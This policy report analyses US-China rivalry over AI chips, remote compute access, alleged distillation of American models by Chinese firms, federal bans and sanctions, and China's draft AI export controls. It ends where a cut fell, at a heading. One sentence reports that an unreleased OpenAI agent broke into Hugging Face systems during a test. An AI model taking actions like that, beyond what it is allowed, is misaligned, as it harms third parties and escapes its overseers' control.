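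On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She didn't say why or whether sales might resume. The headline of Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's own action and doesn't mention Chinese import limits. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that national security was causing major changes in the company's market, which could refer to either government. Nvidia also had little commercial reason to send more chips, since so many were already waiting in Hong Kong.

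### Why Beijing held back chips it had wanted

Fear of backdoors does not explain the pattern of approvals very well, although security is the only reason a Chinese regulator gave publicly for questioning the H20. The H200 arrangement could only have added to that worry, since an American laboratory handles the chips before delivery. But if officials believed the H200 was dangerous, they would probably not have let two of the country's largest internet companies install 10,000 each. To limit the risk, they could also have barred the chips from government and military networks and let private companies buy as many as they wanted.

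Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains the rationing better. Huawei and its rivals need sales to pay for new designs and programmers to write software for their chips. Most AI developers have written their software for Nvidia's chips, and a company that can buy an H200 has little reason to rewrite it for Chinese ones. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects, a rule that would make little sense as a response to one suspect product. Letting in a few tens of thousands of H200s gives the leading AI companies some help with training while leaving most of the market to domestic suppliers.

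There is some evidence that Beijing was also bargaining. On 15 September 2025, while negotiators were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. Refusing the chips also means that Washington can ask for little in return for allowing their sale, because Beijing doesn't appear to want them. The approvals of summer 2026 came between Trump's visit to Beijing and Xi's visit to Washington, so they might have been a goodwill gesture. But Beijing kept most of the restrictions through a truce and two summits, and if it had been holding back purchases mainly as a bargaining tool, it would probably have traded them for something by then.

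Chinese AI companies and the state clearly want different things, since companies ordered the chips whenever both governments allowed it. It is less clear that the ministries disagree with each other. The Ministry of Commerce condemns American restrictions, the Cyberspace Administration looks for security risks, and the National Development and Reform Commission decides how many foreign chips companies may buy. Their positions may seem contradictory because each body has a different job. Beijing may also object to the controls on principle, because they let Washington decide when China gets chips, and still prefer not to buy many when Washington allows it.

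The reports about purchase limits come almost entirely from unnamed people speaking to foreign journalists, so all of these explanations are inferences. The amounts Beijing allowed best fit industrial policy as the main motive, with security concerns making the limits easier to justify.

### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

How much China loses by refusing Nvidia chips depends on how many AI chips its own companies can make, and estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the difference may come from Huawei's large stock of processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of each chip, which TSMC made before discovering that Huawei was the real customer. An estimate that includes chips assembled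 from those dies will be much higher than one that includes only what Chinese factories can produce.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Each 910C contains two dies. Bloomberg also reported that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, hoped to deliver 500,000 AI chips that year. Unnamed sources described these targets in 2025, before production began, so actual output may have been lower.

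The chips are also slower than Nvidia's. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800, roughly four-fifths that of an H200. The Ascend 950, which Huawei planned to release in early 2026, has a TPP of only 8,000 by the company's own figures, though it can handle lower-precision calculations that the 910C can't. Huawei makes up for some of the gap by linking many chips together, as in its CloudMatrix system, which connects 384 910Cs. Such systems use a lot of electricity, but China has more to spare than the United States does.

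On these figures, the H200s in Hong Kong have about a quarter more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. Releasing them would give Chinese AI companies a large boost in computing power, but it would also flood the market that Beijing wants Huawei to supply.

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire argues for keeping the chip controls, and Kessler enforces them, so both have reason to emphasise Chinese weakness. SemiAnalysis was less pessimistic about Huawei's output, but expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS had cut off in December 2024, to limit it in 2026.

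### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. A company in Shenzhen could send its data over the internet to a Malaysian data centre, train a model on rented processors there and download the result, without the chips ever entering China. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this was legal because BIS had advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and had reaffirmed that view in 2014.

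Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad than either government allowed them to use on the mainland. Washington had never licensed Nvidia's newer B300 for China, but data centres elsewhere in Asia had it. This probably made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200, since leading Chinese companies could train models abroad while Chinese chipmakers kept their domestic customers.

The arrangement came under pressure in the autumn of 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, which was illegal regardless of BIS's position on renting. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead the company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce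 and Justice departments said Nvidia had placed Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

Nvidia began tightening its own terms before the government did. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider could therefore keep many Chinese customers, but not rely on them for most of its revenue.

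### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule uses "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following Trump's executive order. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

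The main test concerns the data centre's customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

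"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer crosses the threshold with its 758th chip. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. That cluster has a TPP of about 32 million, well over twice the threshold. A company that needs only a few hundred chips to run a finished model could stay below the threshold.

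Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts together the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. A data centre that bought 2,000 H200s for Japanese customers would need a licence before assigning half of them to a Chinese company.

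A second test depends only on where the chips go. It covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and applies even to small shipments for local customers. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but they must still pass the customer test.

| Example | Does it need a licence under the rule? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan buys 1,000 H200s to rent to a Chinese AI company | Yes, because they total 15.8 million TPP |
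| It buys 500 for the same customer and has no linked sites | No, because they total 7.9 million TPP |
| It buys 1,000 for the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, because the ultimate parent is Chinese |
| It buys 1,000 that a Chinese shopping site will use only to recommend products | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
| A Malaysian company buys 100 for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
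| An American cloud company sends 100 to its own site in Malaysia for local customers | No, if the exporter files the required reports |

The exemption for recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, helps companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. BIS thinks these systems pose less of a security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so data-centre operators will have to find out what their customers are running.

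BIS says it will review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so Chinese companies can still rent computing power with its permission. Data centres that already provide them with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. The rule also makes it harder for certain foreign chip designers to use advanced factories in third countries, a route like the one Huawei used to get its dies from TSMC.

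The market seems to have reacted quickly. By 25 November, B300 rental prices were falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers instead (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). This suggests Chinese companies had been renting a considerable share of the capacity. Nvidia's earlier limit on Chinese revenue may have contributed to the fall in prices, and the speed of the fall could partly reflect panic.

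### China's reaction to the rule

The next day, China's Foreign Ministry and Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) both accused Washington of breaking an agreement, but they described the agreement differently. The Foreign Ministry referred only to the two sides' "common understandings", Xinhua reported, while MOFCOM cited the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", in the Global Times translation. By invoking Xi and Trump personally, MOFCOM made the rule a matter of whether Washington keeps its president's word. Both ministries also complained of interference in normal trade between China and other countries.

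The published agreements offer little support for the charge. The Busan truce left the American chip controls in place, and neither government announced a promise not to add new ones. Beijing has a better case if it is referring to "constructive strategic stability", but only under its own definition of that phrase, which Washington never accepted.

American officials knew that Beijing might object strongly. When Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS then issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) likewise places China's threat of countermeasures days before the summit.

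Bessent's Treasury helped write the rule and also leads the trade talks with China, so it is hard to blame the rule's timing on a junior agency. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, welcomed the rule and said it would help protect the American lead in the AI race.

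MOFCOM had announced no countermeasure by early December. It may be waiting to see how many licences BIS grants, or it may not want to risk the truce over computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreigners.

Beijing could also respond by letting more of the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. The rule makes keeping them out more harmful to Chinese companies, which can no longer count on renting better chips elsewhere. If the NDRC still keeps most of them off the mainland in 2027, that would be strong evidence that it puts the growth of Chinese chipmakers ahead of the immediate needs of Chinese AI companies. MOFCOM will have a chance to retaliate when its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls expires on 10 January, more than five weeks before the data centres' licensing deadline.

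## American measures against Chinese AI models

In 2026 American officials began to act against Chinese AI models and their makers, accusing Chinese companies of copying American AI, threatening them with sanctions and ordering civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek's products. The US government can refuse to license chip exports, but it cannot recall a model that a Chinese company has already put online for anyone to copy.

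### Why Chinese companies publish their models

A customer who downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers and train it further on its own data. The developer earns nothing from the download but gains users who build products around the model and may later pay for a hosted version. Jin and colleagues compare this with Android, which drew many companies onto one platform. They also found that the best adaptations of open models by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and that small models gained the most.

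Releasing open models also suits a company that is short of chips, because people who download a model supply their own computing power. A company that sells access to a closed model has to supply the computing power for every answer. The chip controls therefore probably made openness more attractive, but its commercial advantages would have existed without them.

### How far the models have spread

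State media often cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that by early September, Chinese models had handled more of its traffic than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. Four of the five most used models were Chinese. But usage of the leading one, from Tencent, had risen by 379% in a week, which suggests that developers on the service switch quickly. OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are a poor measure of the whole market.

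Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American developers copied the code projects of the main open models at similar rates just after release, but that growth levelled off sooner in the United States. However, they sorted developers crudely, by time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese. GitHub, the site they studied, records time in UTC, so the "Chinese" hours include the European working day and part of the American morning. They used the same method to conclude that Chinese developers reacted more strongly to American export controls, so that finding is less certain too.

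American patents almost never mention Chinese models, although researchers at American companies discuss them in papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers prefer not to disclose use of the models. The models may also be less common in commercial products, and it is impossible to tell from patents which explanation is right.

Some American companies depend on Chinese open models. Nearly 200 American startups asked their government not to cut off access to them, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face defended itself with a model from the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

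### Company choice or state strategy

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University who often meets Chinese economic and foreign policy officials, wants the state to promote this spread much more aggressively. In *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay from September 2025, he argues that data and cash flow will eventually decide the contest with the United States. He reasons that if Chinese AI is first to get data and payments from the more than six billion people outside the two countries, it will improve faster than American AI.

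He therefore wants China to win other countries' markets early, using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure, and to sell at a loss if necessary. The products would include driverless cars, household robots, and medical and even military systems. He also wants Chinese developers to keep offering free and open models around the world. He compares this to Mao's civil war strategy of building strength in the countryside before taking the cities.

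Releasing models openly would help Di's strategy only if many users later bought hosted services or machines from Chinese companies, and he doesn't estimate how many would. A hospital in Kenya that runs a free Chinese model on its own server, for example, sends neither data nor money to China. He also attributes Chinese skill in algorithms to ethnic talent, and his best evidence is photographs of mathematics olympiad winners.

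Di's essay is nonetheless useful because it is franker than official statements, such as MOFCOM's talk of the "inclusive sharing" of AI. He writes of grabbing land. Like the White House, he wants to use public finance and diplomacy to win foreign customers. In her introduction to the translation, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wonders whether Washington's export drive might inadvertently help its Chinese competitors.

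Di describes openness as a path that Chinese companies chose, and he sees strategic value in the result. The dates mostly support him. Alibaba published more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, before DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and before the State Council gave open source its own section in the AI Plus plan. But Di is wrong to say that Chinese companies "uniformly" choose openness. Jin and colleagues note that Moonshot and Z.ai kept some models closed and became more open later.

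Chinese planners had encouraged open collaboration since 2015, but in general terms and mostly for software. The companies applied the idea to large AI models for their own reasons, and the leadership adopted it as national strategy after it had worked. By July 2026 Xi was calling for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. His government may value openness less when it wants to keep a technology in China, and it later proposed its own limits on AI exports.

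### The first distillation charges

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning steps are especially useful. The developer spends much less on finding good answers by trial and error or paying experts to write them, but it still needs chips and a capable model of its own to train.

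Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of stealing secrets from their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, repeated the charge in a memo and promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

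In June, the United States put off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to unnamed sources in Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026).

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

In mid-July Moonshot, a Beijing startup, published Kimi K3. The model alarmed American officials because it came close to the best American models and anyone could download it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and storing them at 8 bits each takes the memory of at least 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Few customers can run a model that size themselves, but any cloud company with enough chips can offer it.

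Within days Axios reported that parts of the administration wanted what would amount to a ban on foreign open models. Chinese experts told the Global Times that this showed American anxiety about losing a monopoly and would not stop China's progress (Zhang, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, 2026). Cai Cuihong warned that restrictions could turn the race into one for the adoption of open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions on 21 July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026).

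A day later Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, Claude Fable 5, to build K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he described an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and "accessed" others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

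Supplying the servers to Moonshot would have required an American licence, but renting time on someone else's chips in Thailand was generally legal until the remote-access rule. Kratsios said both broke export rules but did not explain why renting did.

MOFCOM responded on 27 July by calling the charges "AI hegemony" without factual or legal basis and pointing out that Chinese and American models had come out at nearly the same time, as Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. The timing is a weak defence against the charge of distillation, because a developer can distil another company's model in the last stage of training. However, the short gap between releases does make it harder to believe that Moonshot built the whole model that way.

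The ministry also appealed to American business, citing the startups' letter and saying that some large American companies considered distillation normal and wanted access to Chinese models. It threatened "all necessary measures" only against actions that substantially harmed China's interests, and asked for more dialogue on AI.

### What the September advisory establishes

The NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed American account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, on 8 September 2026. The agencies, which handle electronic spying, cyber defence and federal policing, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of words, from American models since late 2024. American companies do not sell these models in China, but the agencies said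 the Chinese companies got access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the secrecy and scale of the Chinese companies' distillation and to its violation of terms of use, and they maintain that it is the "core" of those companies' work, not a supplement. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. A company that flagged the wrong account would give an honest customer worse answers.

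The agencies allege that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after that period and eight months after R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which would explain some of the other late entries. The error suggests careless drafting, but it doesn't clear DeepSeek, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before R1. The list for Moonshot includes a small model that OpenAI had published with open weights. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool to write its own software, which is not distillation.

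The claim about the "core" is the hardest to assess. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. But developers use such answers late in training, when a small number of good examples can greatly change how a model behaves. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the answers, and only the Chinese companies could do that. The agencies also write that the Chinese government "likely" knew, without giving details.

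MOFCOM replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was in any case a neutral technique that companies everywhere used (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). In Xinhua's report, the ministry did not say that the six companies had never distilled American models, or that they had kept to the terms of use. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, but it did not name them. The comparison is also imperfect, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows distillation, whereas the American companies forbid rivals to use their models' answers this way.

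The agencies name companies, models and methods, so Chen and Li go too far when they complain that the agencies provided no evidence at all. But outsiders cannot check these claims. The American companies are well placed to see who sends them requests, but they cannot see what a customer does with the answers, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

Chinese developers probably trained on large quantities of American models' answers, especially since China's Ministry of Commerce defended the practice. Nobody has shown that this accounts for most of their progress or that the Chinese government took part. American officials call it theft, but breaking a supplier's terms of use is not automatically theft of a trade secret. An analyst quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* had said in the spring that such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated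 or not".

### The reply to Anthropic's chief executive

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought any global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

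The next day, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Foreign Ministry commented only when a reporter asked, with spokesman Guo Jiakun saying on 14 September that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He made no threats, which is unsurprising because Amodei is a private citizen and Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later.

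Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society identified the problem with Amodei's proposal from Beijing's point of view. She asked what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington was also denying China computing power. Amodei could answer that rivals can agree on limits without helping each other, as Washington and Moscow did. But the country that is behind would be agreeing to stay behind, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

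### The order on DeepSeek

On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order for civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, but it does not cover other Chinese AI companies (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, 2026). Several agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Navy, had already banned DeepSeek from their devices.

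DHS dated the order 24 July, two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, but published it only after Xi's September visit to Washington. Agencies had 60 days from its issue to ask for an exception. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before DHS published the order. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that the notice does not make clear how to count the 60 days.

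DHS was mainly worried about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state can demand access to them, so an official who typed a question into the company's app might reveal something sensitive. This is a good reason to ban the app, but it does not apply to a model downloaded to an American server, which need not send anything to China. About downloaded models, DHS argued only that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and the research it cited concerned the iPhone app.

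The order may have little practical effect on federal agencies. It applies to 102 of them, but there was no public sign that any had been using DeepSeek in its operations, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order may affect the government's software suppliers more, because they now have a reason to avoid DeepSeek in all their products.

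### Sanctions over stolen Google secrets

The State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies the same day. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Another was MiraclePlus, a startup incubator that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and the other three had links to MiraclePlus. The department said Ding had claimed his company could replicate Google's AI infrastructure.

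The evidence is much stronger in this case, which does not involve distillation. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that a judge later threw out the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. As it stands, the outcome supports the charge of theft but not the claim that Ding stole for the Chinese state. It also provides little evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot, because Ding had no known part in their models.

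### Condemnation and an offer to talk

MOFCOM responded to both measures in one statement on 20 October. It called the federal order discriminatory and an abuse of national security. It also described the order as covering AI from "Chinese companies" in general, which made it sound broader than it was. It said the sanctions had seriously harmed Chinese companies, and credited China's progress in AI to long investment in research. It then demanded that Washington revoke the restrictions, and in the same sentence hoped that the Americans would carry out what the two presidents had agreed and "make good use" of the AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry also promised that day to protect Chinese companies' rights, but neither ministry announced a countermeasure.

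In September MOFCOM had promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. When Washington did act in October, the ministry returned to a vaguer threat of "all necessary measures". This did not contradict its September promise, because DHS had based its order on data security and the State Department had based its sanctions on the Google case. The ministry also had few ways to retaliate in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, so a ban would have cost them almost nothing. Retaliating with rare earths instead would have endangered a truce that both presidents had just agreed to extend.

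MOFCOM had already made similar requests for dialogue in July and September. Its repetition of the request shows that Beijing did not want the dispute to end the talks. The ministry made the request in a statement about sanctions and market access, which also shows that it would like to use the talks to address those issues. Amodei and others in the United States want to talk to China about the dangers of AI.

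## China's own restrictions on exporting AI technology

On 16 October 2026, four days before it condemned the American measures against Chinese AI companies, MOFCOM proposed controls on China's own AI exports. For years Chinese officials had worried mainly about foreign technology that China could not buy. They began to worry more about losing Chinese AI after the American company Meta tried to buy the startup Manus.

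### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, a company with Chinese founders, attracted wide attention for its AI agent in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. American policy gave the founders reasons to leave China. Manus ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, and had taken American venture capital just as Washington was restricting investment in Chinese AI.

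Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for roughly $2 billion, according to OODA Loop's *In blocking Meta-Manus deal, China sent a powerful reminder to Mark Zuckerberg*. Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, reports that several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the article says, the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. It adds that Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was operating independently again.

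According to National Review's *Beijing's Hostage Strategy in the AI Race*, the investigators were officially examining whether the sale had broken rules on foreign investment or technology exports. Rong says the underlying objection was that Manus had developed its technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and sold both to an American giant. A research institute at Fudan University called this going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning that the company had tried to wash off its Chinese origin. On this view, China keeps a claim on technology developed there even after the company has left. The US government uses similar reasoning when it controls foreign goods that contain American technology.

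Zhao Minghao, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, titled an essay on the lessons of the case *The US Steps Up Its AI Competition with China*, presenting a Chinese veto as an episode in American competition. At a Shanghai forum in May, Zhao said that American policy had moved from governing the risks of AI to speeding up innovation, and recommended gradual, practical talks (Zhao 2026, *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*).

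The veto probably had more to do with precedent than with the technology itself, since Manus had not trained a leading model of its own. If Manus could leave China and sell itself to Meta, other Chinese startups could do the same. Regulators had rarely needed to stop advanced technology from leaving the country, and Kendra Schaefer told the Trivium China podcast in July that the deal had shown them they lacked the tools to do so.

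New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. GMT Eight's *China’s New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI* (2026) interprets them as an attempt to keep technology, data and talent within reach of Chinese regulators.

### Limits on travel

National Review also describes reports that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, and calls this a "hostage strategy". Two people under investigation are weak evidence of a general policy, but earlier reports described wider limits. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers would reveal secrets and that the Americans might detain them, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018.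 The Information reported that March that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Beijing has published no such rule. Informal advice works well because a researcher whose company depends on official goodwill may comply without an order. It also has a drawback for China, whose researchers miss conferences and contacts abroad.

### What the draft list covers

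The October proposal would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China has kept since 2001. As MOFCOM explained when it revised the catalogue in July 2025, companies may not export prohibited technologies at all and need a licence for restricted ones. For any other technology, they need only register the contract. Schaefer notes that China used this catalogue to prevent an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology.

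MOFCOM's joint announcement with the science ministry (2026) proposes 40 additions to China's export controls: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Across the three fields, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The prohibited AI technologies include software that uses AI to write malicious code and keep changing it. Rong adds models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Tools that help people find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, not prohibited. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists methods for designing AI chips from stacked or closely joined pieces of silicon.

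According to Rong, a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best. The training threshold is high for Chinese companies. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. Most Chinese models will probably meet the size or ranking test first. The ranking test is awkward for companies because they cannot know before release where a model will rank.

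| Model | Parameters | Weights published? | Effect of the draft, in Rong's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | The published version is exempt |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Yes | The published version is exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Exempt, despite a top-ten ranking |

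The export restrictions have separate criteria for AI agents. One covers planning systems that can break a job into at least 20 steps, complete at least 90% of them, and meet an accuracy requirement. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together.

Headlines exaggerated the proposal. Rong's headline calls it an "AI ban", and Chan Ho-Him's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) implies that the draft is already in force. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that an export control is usually not a ban.

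### Foreign data centres and open weights

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. MOFCOM does not count a foreigner's use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) as an export, because the model stays on the company's servers. It does not count light versions that run on a user's own device as exports either.

The exemption benefits Chinese companies, which earn money from foreign users through hosted services. But it would also let a foreign rival query a restricted Chinese model through its API and train on the answers, as Chinese companies allegedly did with American models. MOFCOM would have difficulty calling this a transfer of technology because it has defended distillation as a neutral technique.

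Suppose a company in Hangzhou has an unpublished model with 2.5 trillion parameters, and a bank in Dubai wants to use it. The company could answer the bank's requests from servers in China without a licence. If the company put the model in its own cloud in Dubai, it would be exporting restricted technology. MOFCOM says it could get an automatic licence for this, because the risk is fairly easy to control. If the bank wanted the model in its own data centre, where its engineers could copy the weights, the company would need an ordinary licence, which MOFCOM could refuse.

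Suppose Moonshot wants to publish the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3. That would also be an export of restricted technology, but MOFCOM promises automatic licences for open-source releases, issued almost as soon as a company files. Once the weights were public, they would fall outside the controls, and the Dubai bank could download them. Moonshot could therefore release its model to everyone more easily than the Hangzhou company could sell its own to one bank.

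The draft is milder than some options officials considered. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took place in June 2026, and that one option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. According to the Financial Times, officials also discussed stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. MOFCOM instead promised automatic licences for manufacturing chips abroad, which makes sense because China's own factories cannot make the best chips.

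Schaefer guessed in July that Beijing would let companies offer new models online at once but require a security assessment before they released the weights. MOFCOM's promise of immediate licences is more generous. But Schaefer also warned that MOFCOM knows little about AI safety and is slow to approve exports even when everyone involved wants them to go ahead. She gave the example of cross-border data transfers, where officials stopped approving applications because they had no clear definition of safe data. A delay of a few months would matter far more to an AI company than to a seller of metals.

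### The interim registration duty

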